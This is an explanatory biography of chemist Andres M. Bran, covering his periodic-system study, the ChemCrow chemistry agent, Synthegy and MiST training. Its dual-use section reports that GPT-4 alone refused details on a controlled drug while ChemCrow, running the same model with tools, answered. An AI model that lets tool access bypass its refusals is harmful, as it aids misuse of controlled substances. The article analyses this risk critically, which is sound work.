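# Andres M. Bran: chemist, co-author of ChemCrow and co-founder of b12 labs

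## Education and first research, 2016 to 2023

Andres M. Bran is a Colombian-trained chemist who applies large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to chemistry. In 2025 he and Zlatko Jončev founded b12 labs, a San Francisco company where he is chief technology officer. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator describes the company's business as planning and making molecules that are otherwise hard to make. Bran is joint first author of *ChemCrow* (2023), which presented a system connecting the language model GPT-4 to 18 software tools, most of them for chemistry.

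He publishes as Andres M. Bran and also appears as Andres Marulanda Bran. EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne where he did his doctoral research, lists him as Andres Camilo Marulanda Bran.

### Molecules as text

Most of Bran's work depends on writing chemistry in a form that a language model can read. Ethyl acetate, a small molecule used as a solvent in many nail-polish removers, is enough to explain the vocabulary.

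SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of characters. Letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose side branches, an equals sign marks a double bond, and the reader infers most of the hydrogens. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is CCO, which represents two carbons and an oxygen in a row. Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, is CC(=O)O. Ethyl acetate is CCOC(C)=O, which begins with the CCO of ethanol. A molecule can be written correctly in several ways, so OCC is also ethanol.

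Retrosynthesis means planning how to make a molecule by working backwards from it to simpler starting materials. For ethyl acetate, a chemist would mentally cut the bond between the oxygen in the middle of the chain and the carbon to its right. The two pieces become ethanol and acetic acid, which are both cheap to buy, so the plan can stop there. If nobody sold ethanol, the chemist would go back another step, to ethylene (C=C) and water (O). A drug molecule may have dozens of places to cut, and the chemist must also plan how to make the pieces each cut leaves.

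A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, which can then answer questions and follow instructions. *A Review of Large Language Models and Autonomous Agents in Chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) describes the usual design. The model splits text into fragments called tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. It then calculates how strongly each token bears on the others (a step called attention) and gives a probability to every possible next token. After "ethanol and acetic acid react to form ethyl", a good model gives "acetate" a high probability. The first round of training needs only a lot of unlabelled text. Developers then usually train the model further on sample instructions with good answers, and may add reinforcement learning, which rewards good output.

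An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, calls software or machines, and reads the results. If a user asks for a way to make ethyl acetate, the model might request the compound's SMILES string from a database, pass it to a retrosynthesis program, read back "ethanol and acetic acid", and look both up in a supplier's catalogue before answering. Agents appeal to chemists because the separate programs already exist and are often better than a language model at their narrow jobs. Ramos and colleagues sort those jobs into predicting a compound's properties, proposing new compounds with wanted properties, and working out how to make them. They treat automation, the area where agents are used, as a fourth problem connected to the other three.

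### Medellín and Rochester

Bran studied chemistry at the Universidad de Antioquia in Medellín from 2016 to 2022. In 2021, while an undergraduate, he held an i-Scholar fellowship at the University of Rochester in New York State. The competitive programme is for students outside the United States who plan to do a doctorate in chemistry. In the 2025 edition, students did full-time research under a faculty member for eight to ten weeks, according to the University of Rochester's *iScholar*.

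His adviser there was Andrew White, and the project was to predict the effects of mutations in proteins with language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write it as a string with one letter for each. A protein language model learns from very large collections of natural sequences to guess a letter that its trainers have hidden. To judge a mutation, a researcher can hide the letter at that position and compare two of the model's probabilities:

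score = log p(mutant letter) − log p(original letter)

A strongly negative score means that the new letter looks out of place given the rest of the chain, and such a change is more likely to damage the protein. Scoring every possible letter at every position produces a table of predictions without any laboratory measurements of that protein. The method can usefully rank mutations across proteins with very different functions, but it directly measures how unusual a sequence looks, and whether the protein still works is inferred from that.

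White joined Rochester as an assistant professor in 2015 and received tenure in 2020, according to White (2026), *Automating Scientific Discovery at Scale*. In 2023 he and Sam Rodriques founded FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco that builds AI systems for scientific research. In November 2025 they launched a commercial spin-off, Edison Scientific, and wrote in Rodriques and White (2025), *Announcing Edison Scientific*, that they would run both organisations for the time being. Edison Scientific lists White as co-founder and chief technology officer.

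### The periodic system, recomputed

In 2022 Bran was an intern at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig, where he worked on mathematical chemistry and used data to study the history of chemistry. His first-author paper from this period, *The six stages of the convergence of the periodic system*, appeared in *Communications Chemistry* on 2 May 2023. He and his co-authors, Peter Stadler, Jürgen Jost and Guillermo Restrepo, asked whether the periodic system of the elements still holds when derived afresh from everything chemists have made since it was first formulated.

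Lothar Meyer and Dmitri Mendeleev built their systems in the 1860s from the order of the elements by atomic weight and from resemblances between elements, which they inferred mainly from the compounds that elements form. Chlorine and bromine, for example, belong together because they combine with other elements in the same proportions. *Challenges for the periodic systems of elements* (2019) puts the number of substances then available for such comparisons at about 12 thousand, involving 60 elements. That number has since grown exponentially. The order of the elements has barely changed, but resemblances depend on which compounds exist, so the families of elements could in principle have changed a lot. Leal and colleagues (2022), in *The expansion of chemical space in 1826 and in the 1840s*, had already shown that the main features of the 1860s system were detectable in the compounds of the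 1840s. Bran and colleagues extended the analysis to 2021 and measured resemblance differently.

They took their data from Reaxys, the publisher Elsevier's database of chemical substances and reactions. The data included 18,375,580 substances reported in reactions between 1800 and 2021. They merged all isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement. Ethanol (CCO) and dimethyl ether (COC), for instance, both became C₂H₆O, dated by whichever appeared first. This left 3,448,632 formulas.

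Earlier methods counted two elements as similar only if one could replace the other completely. Benzene, C₆H₆, could link hydrogen and bromine only if C₆Br₆ existed. Bran and colleagues allowed partial replacement, which is closer to what chemists see in the lab. For example, replacing one hydrogen in benzene with bromine gives bromobenzene, C₆H₅Br. Removing that hydrogen from benzene, or the bromine from bromobenzene, leaves C₆H₅, so hydrogen and bromine share a "template". The computer removes every possible number of atoms of each element from every formula, then counts the templates that each pair of elements shares.

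Raw counts would favour elements such as carbon and hydrogen, which turn up almost everywhere. The similarity of elements x and y is therefore

s(x, y) = c(x, y) / √(C(x) · C(y))

where c(x, y) is the number of shared templates and C(x) is the sum of x's counts over all elements. With invented numbers: if chlorine and bromine share 60 templates, and their totals are 200 and 150, the similarity is 60 divided by the square root of 30,000, or about 0.35. The scale runs from 0 to 0.5.

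To compare the systems of different years, the researchers used a search program to arrange each year's elements in a single line, with similar ones close together. They ran it 50 times for each year and kept the 15 best lines to represent that year. They then checked how many of the close neighbours in one year were also close neighbours in another. Separately, they used an image-processing program to look for families of elements, which show up as bright squares in a picture of the table of similarities.

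Breaks in how well each year's system survived into later years gave the six stages.

| Years | What happened to the system | What survives today |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1826 | Chemists discovered elements at the fastest rate in history, and each arrival upset the few known resemblances | Very little |
| 1826–1860 | Discovery slowed, chemists explored the compounds of a fairly stable set of elements, and the core structure emerged | About 65% |
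| 1860–1900 | Organic chemistry took over the growth in compounds, and Meyer and Mendeleev published their systems | About 80% |
| 1900–1948 | Synthesis mostly repeated known patterns, while gallium, germanium, rhenium and some lanthanoids formed new families | About 80% |
| 1948–1980 | New chemistry from wartime research unsettled the families again | Less than from the stage before |
| From 1980 | New materials and organometallic compounds multiplied, with little effect on the families | Nearly all |

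The relapse after 1948 is the most interesting result. War work needed pure uranium, but uranium ore often contained rare-earth impurities. The separation method that solved this problem also gave chemists their first pure samples of the lanthanoids, which they began using to make compounds. Fluorine chemistry, which also had military backing, expanded so much that it helped split a large, old family of non-metals. Uranium joined the actinoids only in this stage, after long resembling various transition metals.

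Chemists dispute where hydrogen belongs in the periodic table. Bran and colleagues found that it resembled the alkali metals until the mid-19th century and the halogens once organic compounds dominated the record, so the answer depends on the date. They also tested the two proposed memberships of group 3 that an international committee has considered. Neither matched the data at any point in 221 years. Scandium and yttrium instead formed one family with all the lanthanoids.

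Bran and colleagues conclude that the periodic system will probably stay much as it is. New elements decay too fast to form many compounds. A known element could change families only if its new formulas outnumbered its established ones, which have accumulated over two centuries. They call this a hypothesis and allow that a deliberate effort to diversify chemistry might in theory alter the table within two decades.

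Some of the stability is built into the method, because each year's calculation includes all earlier compounds. This cannot explain all of it, since the number of known substances doubles about every 16 years. Those known in 1980 make up only about a sixth of the 2021 total, and the rest could have changed the families but did not. Bran and colleagues raise a more serious concern, which is that chemists use the periodic table to decide what to make. After 1925, chemists began making silicon and germanium compounds by copying reactions that worked for carbon, which is above both in the table, and the new compounds led to a family of silicon, germanium and tin. The convergence therefore partly reflects chemists' habits. Another limitation is that formulas leave out structure. Bran and colleagues considered using SMILES and similar formats, but these assume fixed rules about how many bonds an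 atom can form, and the study needed to leave such rules open.

### Lausanne

Bran began his doctorate with Philippe Schwaller in 2022. Schwaller trained in materials science at EPFL, spent five years at IBM Research in Zurich and completed a doctorate in chemistry at the University of Bern in 2021, according to the Laboratory of Artificial Chemical Intelligence's *Philippe Schwaller*. He returned to EPFL as a tenure-track assistant professor in February 2022 and set up that laboratory, known as LIAC. When he won the university's Latsis Award in 2025, LIAC had more than twenty members from over fifteen nationalities, according to EPFL (2025).

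Schwaller became known for a program that treats a chemical reaction as a translation problem. In *Molecular Transformer*, Schwaller, Laino and colleagues (2018) trained a network to read the SMILES of the starting materials and write the SMILES of the product. Given CCO and CC(=O)O, it should produce CCOC(C)=O. Many earlier programs matched molecules against a library of reaction rules, which people wrote by hand or extracted with tools that themselves relied on such rules. The Molecular Transformer used no rules and learned from several hundred thousand reactions in patents. The researchers doubled the training data by adding equivalent SMILES for the same molecules.

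On a standard test of 40,000 reactions, the model's first answer was right 90.4% of the time, against 85.6% for the best previous method. The score fell to 78.1% on a harder set that included the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms, which often matters in drugs. Errors also add up over a long synthesis. Schwaller and colleagues gave the example of the antibiotic tetracycline, whose pioneering synthesis took 18 steps. A program that is right 80% of the time at each step has less than a 2% chance of getting all 18 right. They therefore stressed the model's estimate of its own confidence as much as its accuracy. Given one correct and one incorrect prediction, the model would assign higher confidence to the correct one about 89% of the time.

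The Molecular Transformer was a small model, with 12 million parameters, and handled only SMILES, so users could not ask it a question in English or tell it to avoid an expensive reagent. General language models could take such requests but were much less reliable at chemistry. Bran's doctoral work started from this trade-off. He, Schwaller and several dozen others contributed to *14 Examples of How LLMs Can Transform Materials Science and Chemistry* (Jablonka, Ai and colleagues, 2023), a collection of quick prototypes from a hackathon. The ChemCrow preprint came out in April 2023, a few weeks before the periodic-system paper.

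## ChemCrow and its safety checks, 2023 to 2024

Bran and his co-authors built ChemCrow to get around this trade-off. GPT-4 took requests in English and decided what to do next, while specialised programs did the chemistry. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version of their paper, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024), on 8 May 2024, about a year after the preprint. The researchers started from simple tasks that GPT-4 could not do reliably, such as multiplying 12,345 by 98,765 or turning a molecule's systematic name into its structure. A calculator and a name converter do these jobs exactly, so the researchers let the model use both.

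Bran shares first authorship with Sam Cox, who worked with White at the University of Rochester and FutureHouse. The other authors were Schwaller and the doctoral student Oliver Schilter, both at EPFL, and Carlo Baldassari of IBM Research near Zurich. Public research agencies in Switzerland and the United States funded the project, according to the ETH Board's *An AI leap into chemical synthesis*. Schwaller said there that the team chose the name because "crows are known to use tools well". Bran compared the system to "a human expert with access to a calculator and databases", and said the tools made its answers more factual.

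### How the agent works

Each run starts with a prompt that lists the tools available to GPT-4, what each is for and what input each needs, followed by the user's request. GPT-4 must then write in a fixed pattern. It describes where the task stands and what to do next under the heading Thought, names a tool under Action, and gives the tool's input under Action Input. GPT-4 then pauses while an ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result under Observation. The cycle repeats with a new Thought until GPT-4 writes a final answer.

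The pattern comes from two earlier designs for language-model agents, ReAct and MRKL. The researchers implemented it with LangChain, a library for connecting language models to other programs, and ran GPT-4 with very little randomness in its output.

One of their requests was "Plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent". This doesn't specify a compound, so a sensible first Thought is that ChemCrow needs one, and a web search is a sensible first Action. Suppose the Observation mentions DEET, the active ingredient in many repellents. The next step is to convert that name to SMILES, which gives CCN(CC)C(=O)c1cccc(C)c1 (the lower-case letters are the carbon atoms of a benzene ring). GPT-4 passes this string to a planning tool, and the request for a synthesis also triggers automatic safety checks. If the checks find no problem, ChemCrow gets back a procedure and can send it to RoboRXN,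 IBM Research's robotic laboratory, which users access over the internet.

RoboRXN cannot run every procedure that the planning software predicts. Its own software may report errors, such as too little solvent or an invalid purification step, that a chemist would normally have to fix. ChemCrow uses these messages to change the procedure and checks it again until it is valid. It then prompts the user for permission to start the robot.

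Bran and colleagues count 18 tools, although their methods section describes 19, one of which simply puts a question to the user.

| Group | What the tools do |
|---|---|
| General | Search the web, answer questions from scientific papers, run Python code, ask the user a question |
| Molecules | Convert a name to SMILES or a registry number, look up prices and patents, calculate weight, identify reactive groups, compare two molecules, suggest a modified molecule |
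| Reactions | Classify a reaction, predict its product, plan a synthesis, send the plan to the robot |
| Safety | Check for chemical weapons and their precursors, check for explosives, summarise hazards |

These tools range from simple lookups to substantial programs. To answer a question from the literature, for instance, one tool turns passages from papers into lists of numbers, finds the passages closest to the question, and has a language model summarise each one. The summaries go into the prompt so GPT-4 can base its answer on them and cite the papers.

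The comparison tool breaks each molecule into small overlapping fragments and calculates

similarity = fragments in both molecules / fragments in either molecule

If two molecules have 20 kinds of fragment each and share 10, they have 30 different kinds between them, so their similarity is 10/30, or about 0.33. Identical sets score 1. A chemist might use this to judge how close a proposed drug is to a known one. Another tool suggests new molecules by applying 50 reactions that medicinal chemists consider dependable, which makes it more likely that someone could make the result.

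Several of ChemCrow's tools came out of the researchers' earlier work. White had written or co-written the literature tool, the patent lookup and the software for modifying molecules. IBM supplied the programs that predict and plan reactions, which use Schwaller's Molecular Transformer. The team's new work was mostly the layer that lets a language model choose between the tools and pass results from one to the next. They released a public version with 12 of the tools.

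### Four known compounds and a new one

ChemCrow planned four syntheses that RoboRXN then carried out, and each gave the intended compound. One compound was DEET, and the other three were thiourea organocatalysts, small carbon-based molecules that speed up reactions without a metal. For one of these three, the user asked for a thiourea catalyst for the Diels–Alder reaction, a standard way of joining two molecules into a ring, so ChemCrow had to find a suitable catalyst before planning its synthesis.

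All four compounds were already known, so the experiments tested whether the agent could get from an English sentence to a finished product, not whether it could solve a hard synthesis problem. Bran and colleagues say that someone with access to the same tools could have used them one at a time, "with likely the same result". The agent reduced the labour and know-how needed. The process was not fully autonomous, since a person wrote each request and approved each run on the robot.

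The fifth compound was a new chromophore, the kind of molecule that gives dyes their colour by absorbing light. The researchers asked ChemCrow to help find one with its strongest absorption at 369 nanometres. ChemCrow cleaned a table of known chromophores, then trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, and used it to pick a candidate. When chemists made the molecule, its absorption peaked at 336 nanometres.

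The miss was 33 nanometres, or about 9%, and Bran and colleagues describe the result as approximately the desired property. The experiment shows that an agent can run a routine data analysis and arrive at a molecule that chemists can make. But it produced only one molecule, with no comparison, so it cannot show whether ChemCrow picks better candidates than a chemist with the same data would.

### The comparison with GPT-4

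To find out how much the tools helped, the researchers gave ChemCrow and GPT-4 on its own the same 14 tasks in synthesis, molecular design and chemical reasoning. They told GPT-4 to act as an expert chemist but gave it no tools, not even a web browser. Four expert chemists then assessed each pair of answers, making 56 assessments in all. They scored the correctness of the chemistry, the quality of the reasoning and how fully each answer completed the task, and said which answer they preferred.

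Overall, the chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow to GPT-4 alone. ChemCrow's answers were more factually accurate and complete, especially on the harder tasks. The two systems scored about the same for reasoning, as expected, since GPT-4 did the reasoning in both. GPT-4 alone did better on some easy tasks, such as planning the synthesis of DEET or paracetamol. Bran and colleagues attributed this to memorisation, since both compounds are well known and their syntheses were probably in GPT-4's training data. They had also instructed ChemCrow to favour its tools over information from the model's training, which may have lowered its scores on some of these tasks.

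The researchers also had GPT-4 grade the answers, in the role of a teacher marking two students. It favoured plain GPT-4, though in the preprint it had rated the two systems about equally. Neither result reflected the difference that was obvious to the chemists. The grader gave GPT-4 credit for answers that were fluent and looked complete, but did not detect the invented chemistry in them. Bran and colleagues conclude that a model without the knowledge to answer a question cannot mark the answer either, and that such grading is unusable where facts matter. This may be the paper's most widely useful finding, because many researchers were starting to use language models as cheap graders in 2023.

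The tools did not prevent every error. In an example from the preprint, a user asked whether it would be cheaper to make atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, than to buy it. ChemCrow added up the prices of three ingredients and compared the total, $91, with the $6 price of one milligram of the finished drug. But the $91 would have bought 250 milligrams of the main ingredient and half a litre of solvent, enough to make far more than a milligram. The prices were real ones from suppliers, but ChemCrow made a mistake in its reasoning, which it had no tool to help with.

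The comparison also has limits. Four people judged 14 tasks that the researchers had developed with expert chemists, and Bran and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias in how the tasks were selected. Nobody can exactly repeat the runs, because OpenAI controls GPT-4 and users cannot fix every setting. Since the baseline had no tools, the test cannot separate the contribution of the chemistry programs from that of an ordinary web search. Most importantly, the result is from 2023, and newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4. It is good evidence that tools helped GPT-4, but it does not show how much they would help a current model.

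### Coscientist, the award and the reception

Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight, Ben Kline and Gabe Gomes built a similar agent, Coscientist, and described it in *Nature* in 2023. Bran and colleagues acknowledge that it was developed at about the same time as ChemCrow. They say Coscientist concentrates on cloud laboratories, which users operate remotely, while ChemCrow covers a wider range of tasks and tools. They claim that ChemCrow was "one of the first" cases of a chemistry agent acting on the physical world.

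Sources differ on whether ChemCrow was the first agent of its kind or one of the first. Fondation Latsis (2025), writing about Schwaller's Latsis award, also called it one of the first. The University of Chicago's short profile *Andrew White* includes the phrase "first LLM agents in chemistry", and Bran said in AIChE's *AI-Powered Lab Automation in Pharma and the Future of Drug Development* (2026) that his team had been first. Given Coscientist, "one of the first" is the safer description.

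EPFL named two of Schwaller's creations, the Molecular Transformer and ChemCrow, in its award citation. According to the b12 labs profile at Y Combinator, the ChemCrow paper has more than 750 citations.

The same profile credits the paper with "Best Paper at NeurIPS AI for Science". AI for Science was a one-day workshop on 16 December 2023 at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and it had its own organisers and selected its own papers. The workshop programme includes Bran, Cox and colleagues' *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, so the team did present ChemCrow there. But no award is mentioned in that entry, on the conference's page for the workshop, NeurIPS's *AI for Science*, or on the organisers' own site, AI4Science (2023).

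None of these pages lists any winners, so the lack of a mention is only weak evidence against the award. The organisers gave best-paper awards at their next workshop, and AI4Science published those winners on a separate page. The award is therefore plausible, but so far the company is the only source for it.

### Dual use

A system that helps people make molecules can be used for harm as well as good, a problem known as dual use. When a user asks ChemCrow how to make a substance, or asks the robot to make it, one tool automatically checks the substance against international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors. The lists come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, and the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate their export controls. ChemCrow stops if the substance is on a list, and gives a warning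 if it is unlisted but closely resembles a listed substance.

A second check looks up whether official hazard data classify the substance as explosive. For everything else, a third tool can summarise the risks to the person handling the substance and to the environment, and any legal controls. GPT-4 may fill gaps in the public database but must indicate that it has done so. In one published example, a user asks for a way to make paracetamol and for safety information. The check finds no match, and ChemCrow gives a procedure and general laboratory precautions.

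The researchers' view of the remaining risk changed between the two versions of the paper. In the preprint's section on dual use, they wrote that someone could turn ChemCrow to malicious ends "with relative ease", and that the safeguards in language models become fragile once the models have tools. They gave an example of misuse and called additional protective measures essential. In one of their tests, GPT-4 on its own declined to give specifics about a controlled drug, while ChemCrow, running on the same model, answered. They presented this as an example of how tools can enable unintended use.

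The main text of the journal version has no such section and instead discusses "unintended risks", such as accidents when untrained people follow the system's advice, faulty reasoning, and unclear ownership of the results. Bran and colleagues now wrote that ChemCrow's risks were similar to those of using the separate open-source tools, so extensive mitigation was "not currently essential", but developers should consider it if new tools brought notable new risks. They still recommended access controls, safety guidelines and ethical policies in general terms. They also cited earlier warnings about dual use in AI drug discovery and a 2023 paper, co-written by White, on censoring chemical data to reduce the danger.

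The argument for the new position is reasonable. A new system's risk lies in what it adds to people's existing abilities, and a trained chemist could already use most of these programs. ChemCrow's link to the physical world was also narrow. IBM had given the team limited access to RoboRXN for the reported syntheses only, and Bran and colleagues note that people closely supervise any automated chemistry platform. Someone with a plan from ChemCrow but no laboratory would still be far from making a product.

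The argument is much weaker for people who are not trained chemists. Bran and colleagues say that the separate tools are hard to learn and combine, and one of the main benefits they claim for ChemCrow is that it "lowers barriers for non-experts". If combining the tools makes a real difference to a well-meaning beginner, it presumably makes some difference to a malicious one too. The test with the controlled drug also suggests that combining them matters, because the combined system behaved differently from the model alone. It is uncertain how much this mattered in practice, given how often GPT-4 made mistakes in chemistry. The team measured how useful ChemCrow was for legitimate tasks, but did not report testing how much it would help a novice do harm.

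The other difficulty is that the researchers tied any future review to new tools, although the language model matters at least as much. GPT-4 did ChemCrow's reasoning, but LangChain works with many models, so a developer could switch to a far more capable one without changing the tools. The case for light precautions depended partly on the limits of a 2023 model and would have to be made again for each stronger one.

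## Synthesis planning and chemical reasoning models, 2023 to 2026

Separate programs supplied most of the chemistry in ChemCrow, but Bran's later systems rely on the language model's own judgement of chemistry. His most recent work is on training small models to solve chemical problems themselves.

*Transformers and Large Language Models for Chemistry and Drug Discovery*, an October 2023 review chapter by Bran and Schwaller, divides the field's history into three stages. Early programs such as the Molecular Transformer did one task and handled only molecules. Researchers then added other kinds of data, such as spectra and written lab procedures, but each model still had a fixed task. In the third stage, general language models took on open-ended requests, often with the help of tools. Bran and Schwaller point out that chemists explain their reasoning in ordinary language, and ask how far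 a language model could reproduce it. They also discuss abilities that appear only once a model passes a certain size, which became important in Bran's later results.

In 2024 Bran, Jončev and Schwaller tested models on a more basic task, extracting a synthesis route from a paper. Total synthesis papers describe how chemists built a complicated molecule from simple ones, and the route forms a graph in which each reaction links starting materials to a product. Their benchmark, *GOSyBench*, measures how much of that graph a system recovers. They tried versions of GPT-4, Claude and Mistral, as well as GPT-4o, which can also read images. The best system reached 73% accuracy, which is useful for searching the literature but too low for building a database without checking.

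### Synthegy

Synthegy is a framework in which a language model scores synthesis routes or reaction steps that conventional software proposes. Bran is first author, with Théo Neukomm, Daniel Armstrong, Jončev and Schwaller, all at EPFL. They posted the preprint on 11 March 2025 and revised it that July. The journal *Matter* published the final version on 24 April 2026.

Conventional retrosynthesis software is good at finding routes that end in materials a chemist can buy, but weak on strategy, such as when to build each ring and whether a reactive part of the molecule needs a protecting group, a temporary cap that takes extra steps to add and remove. Bran, Neukomm and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation* that language models, by contrast, could discuss strategy well but struggled to write valid SMILES.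 Synthegy therefore uses the software to generate routes and the language model only to judge them.

The chemist enters a target molecule and a request in plain English. AiZynthFinder, an open-source retrosynthesis program, generates a varied set of routes. Synthegy writes out each route as text, with the SMILES of every starting material and intermediate and the reaction at each step. The language model receives this text with the request, analyses the route, and scores it with reasons. Synthegy then ranks the routes by score.

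In one example, the request was "Early imidazole ring formation". Imidazole is a five-membered ring containing two nitrogen atoms. For one proposed route, the model's output identified step 4 as the ring-forming reaction, described it as fairly early in the synthesis, and gave the route 9 out of 10. A route that formed the ring in its last step should score much lower. The chemist can check the model's stated reasons against the route.

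"With Synthegy, we're giving chemists the power to just talk," Bran said in EPFL's *AI helps chemists design molecules step by step*. He said earlier tools relied on cumbersome filters and rules.

In the first version, the model ranked routes after AiZynthFinder had finished. The July revision, *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks strategy-aware synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation*, adds the option of using the model during a Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the partial routes that look best so far.

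Synthegy uses a language model as a judge, although the ChemCrow paper had found GPT-4 unusable for grading chemistry. Synthegy's model has a different task, which is mainly to decide whether a route fits a request rather than to spot false chemistry in a fluent answer. In the revised version, the model also assesses whether a route is feasible, which is closer to the task GPT-4 failed at.

### How well the scores hold up

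To test the scores, Bran and colleagues wrote requests for several target molecules, and a small program for each request that computed the right score. For a request to form a ring early, the program finds the reaction that forms the ring and gives more points the further that reaction is from the final product. A route that never forms the ring gets the minimum score. The researchers then measured how closely each language model's scores followed the programs' scores.

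Synthegy was tested with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. GPT-4o mini, the smallest, did no better than random choice even on short routes. Newer models have superseded all five, so the results are a poor guide to what Synthegy could do today.

Models struggled most with long routes. The hardest target had routes of up to 50 reactions, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet could identify those that matched the request, though its performance was far from ideal. Models tended to lump several reactions together and miss details, or misplace reactions in the sequence. Bran and colleagues attribute some of these errors to training that favours short, simple and optimistic answers.

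They also tried published syntheses of atorvastatin, the cholesterol drug, and strychnine, a natural product that is notoriously hard to synthesize. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave high scores to the routes that matched a described strategy, including Robert Woodward's classic strychnine synthesis. These results are encouraging, but Woodward's route is so well known that the model may have learned about it in training.

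The best evidence comes from a double-blind study. According to EPFL, 36 chemists provided 368 valid evaluations, and their judgements agreed with Synthegy's 71.2% of the time on average. EPFL gives no figure for how often chemists agree with one another, so it is unclear whether this rate is good. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review since updated to include the *Matter* paper, counts the study as stronger evidence than attempts to interpret a model's internal attention patterns, because the study compares the system with outside experts. The review also cautions that agreeing with chemists doesn't show that a model reasons as they do.

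These tests support the division of labour, though none establishes that a high-scoring route would work in the laboratory. A later benchmark from another group also supports this division. In *URSA*, Zagribelnyy and colleagues (2026) found that language models can help with high-level strategy but are less reliable than specialised retrosynthesis models at solving the planning problem.

### Reaction mechanisms

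Synthegy's second use is working out reaction mechanisms, the step-by-step movements of electrons that turn starting materials into products. Chemists use mechanisms to explain why reactions work and to predict new reactions. Bran and colleagues break mechanisms down into two kinds of move. In an ionisation, a bond weakens or breaks and one of its atoms takes the electrons. In an attack, an atom with a spare pair of electrons uses them to form a bond with an atom that has room for them.

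Bromomethane (CBr), for instance, reacts with hydroxide to give methanol (CO). An ionisation separates the bromine from the carbon, and an attack then joins the hydroxide's oxygen to the carbon. A program can list every legal move at each step, but most do not lead to the product. The language model scores the moves, and the search follows those with high scores. The user can add reaction conditions, experimental data or a hunch about the mechanism as text.

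In the example reaction, the old bond actually breaks as the new one forms, but the framework has to treat these as separate moves. It therefore cannot distinguish this type of reaction (SN2) from the type in which the bond breaks first (SN1).

The test used 12 reactions of 4 to 14 moves each. At every step, the model scored the correct move and five legal alternatives from 0 to 10. It succeeded only if the correct move scored higher than all the others, which would happen at most 17% of the time by chance. The averages below give each reaction equal weight.

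| Model | Average success | Worst reaction | Best reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 5% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 18% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 18% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 18% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 42% | 100% |

The test is easier than finding a whole mechanism because the model received the correct earlier moves at each step, so its errors could not add up as they do over a long synthesis. A search that keeps several options open can recover from some mistakes, but the table does not measure how often. A written description of the mechanism helped, especially with the weaker models.

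### From judging to proposing

Two preprints from December 2025 extended the laboratory's work on strategy. Bran is third of four authors on *SynthStrategy* (2025), which uses language models to turn synthetic strategies into Python rules that a computer can check, according to b12 labs' *Scientific publications*. He is fourth of six authors on *Synthelite* (Nguyen, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model proposes the retrosynthetic steps directly and chemists can intervene in plain language.

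In Synthelite, the language model does much of the work that Synthegy left to conventional software. A model that proposes chemistry needs to handle molecules reliably, which small models in particular could not do. Bran's other preprint that month was about how to train small models.

### MiST and latent solvability

MiST, or mid-stage scientific training, is extra training on chemistry given to a model before reinforcement learning. Bran and his co-authors posted the MiST preprint in December 2025 and revised it in January 2026. He shares first authorship with Tong Xie of the University of New South Wales in Sydney, among others.

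Reinforcement learning had recently produced large improvements in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program rewards the good ones, and training makes similar attempts more likely. In the version used for MiST, each attempt's influence depends on how it compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

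If every attempt gets the same reward, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the problem. *MiST* (Bran, Xie and colleagues, 2025) therefore centers on whether a task is latently solvable, meaning that the model already gives the correct answer a non-negligible probability. A model that makes 16 attempts at each problem, with a 1% chance of success on each attempt, will produce a correct answer to learn from on about one problem in seven. If the chance is 0.01%, that falls to about one in 600.

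In one of their training runs, the reward for predicting a reaction's product was −1 for invalid SMILES, −0.5 for a valid but wrong molecule, and +1 for the right one. They also rewarded correct formatting. A small model without the extra training levelled off just below −0.5, having learned to write valid molecules but not the correct ones.

Bran and colleagues propose two prerequisites for reinforcement learning in chemistry. One is symbolic competence, the ability to read and write notations such as SMILES. The other is latent chemical knowledge, which means that the right answers are somewhere among those the model might give. They measure the first by taking 10,000 molecules and randomly deleting grammatical characters from their SMILES, each with a probability of 20%. Acetic acid, CC(=O)O, might become CC(=OO, which is invalid because the parenthesis never closes. A competent model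 should find the original much more predictable. The symbolic competence score is

SCS = [r̄(ρ(m)) − r̄(C(m))] / σ_pool

Here C(m) is the correct string for a molecule m, ρ(m) is the damaged one, and r̄ is the average rank of the actual tokens among the model's predictions, where 1 is the top prediction. The paper also describes r as a log-likelihood, but the order of subtraction fits ranks. The score is the gap in average rank between damaged and correct strings, divided by σ_pool, the typical spread of the averages within each set. If the average rank is 9 for damaged strings and 3 for correct ones, and the spread is 4, the score is 1.5. A score of 0 means that the model does not distinguish between the two. A similar score for chemical knowledge compares true descriptions of substances with ones in which the researchers have swapped a sentence.

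### Training and results

The researchers started with two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They first continued the models' pretraining on about 2.9 billion tokens, mostly scientific papers and web pages about chemistry. Wherever a molecule's name appeared, they inserted its SMILES. They also included some general web text to preserve the models' ordinary language skills. They then trained the models on about 1 billion tokens of questions with answers, including examples of step-by-step reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on individual tasks.

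The 7-billion-parameter model reasoned before answering in the first two tasks and answered directly in the other two.

| Stage | SCS | Naming a reaction's type | Predicting a product | Converting a name to SMILES | Generating an inorganic material |
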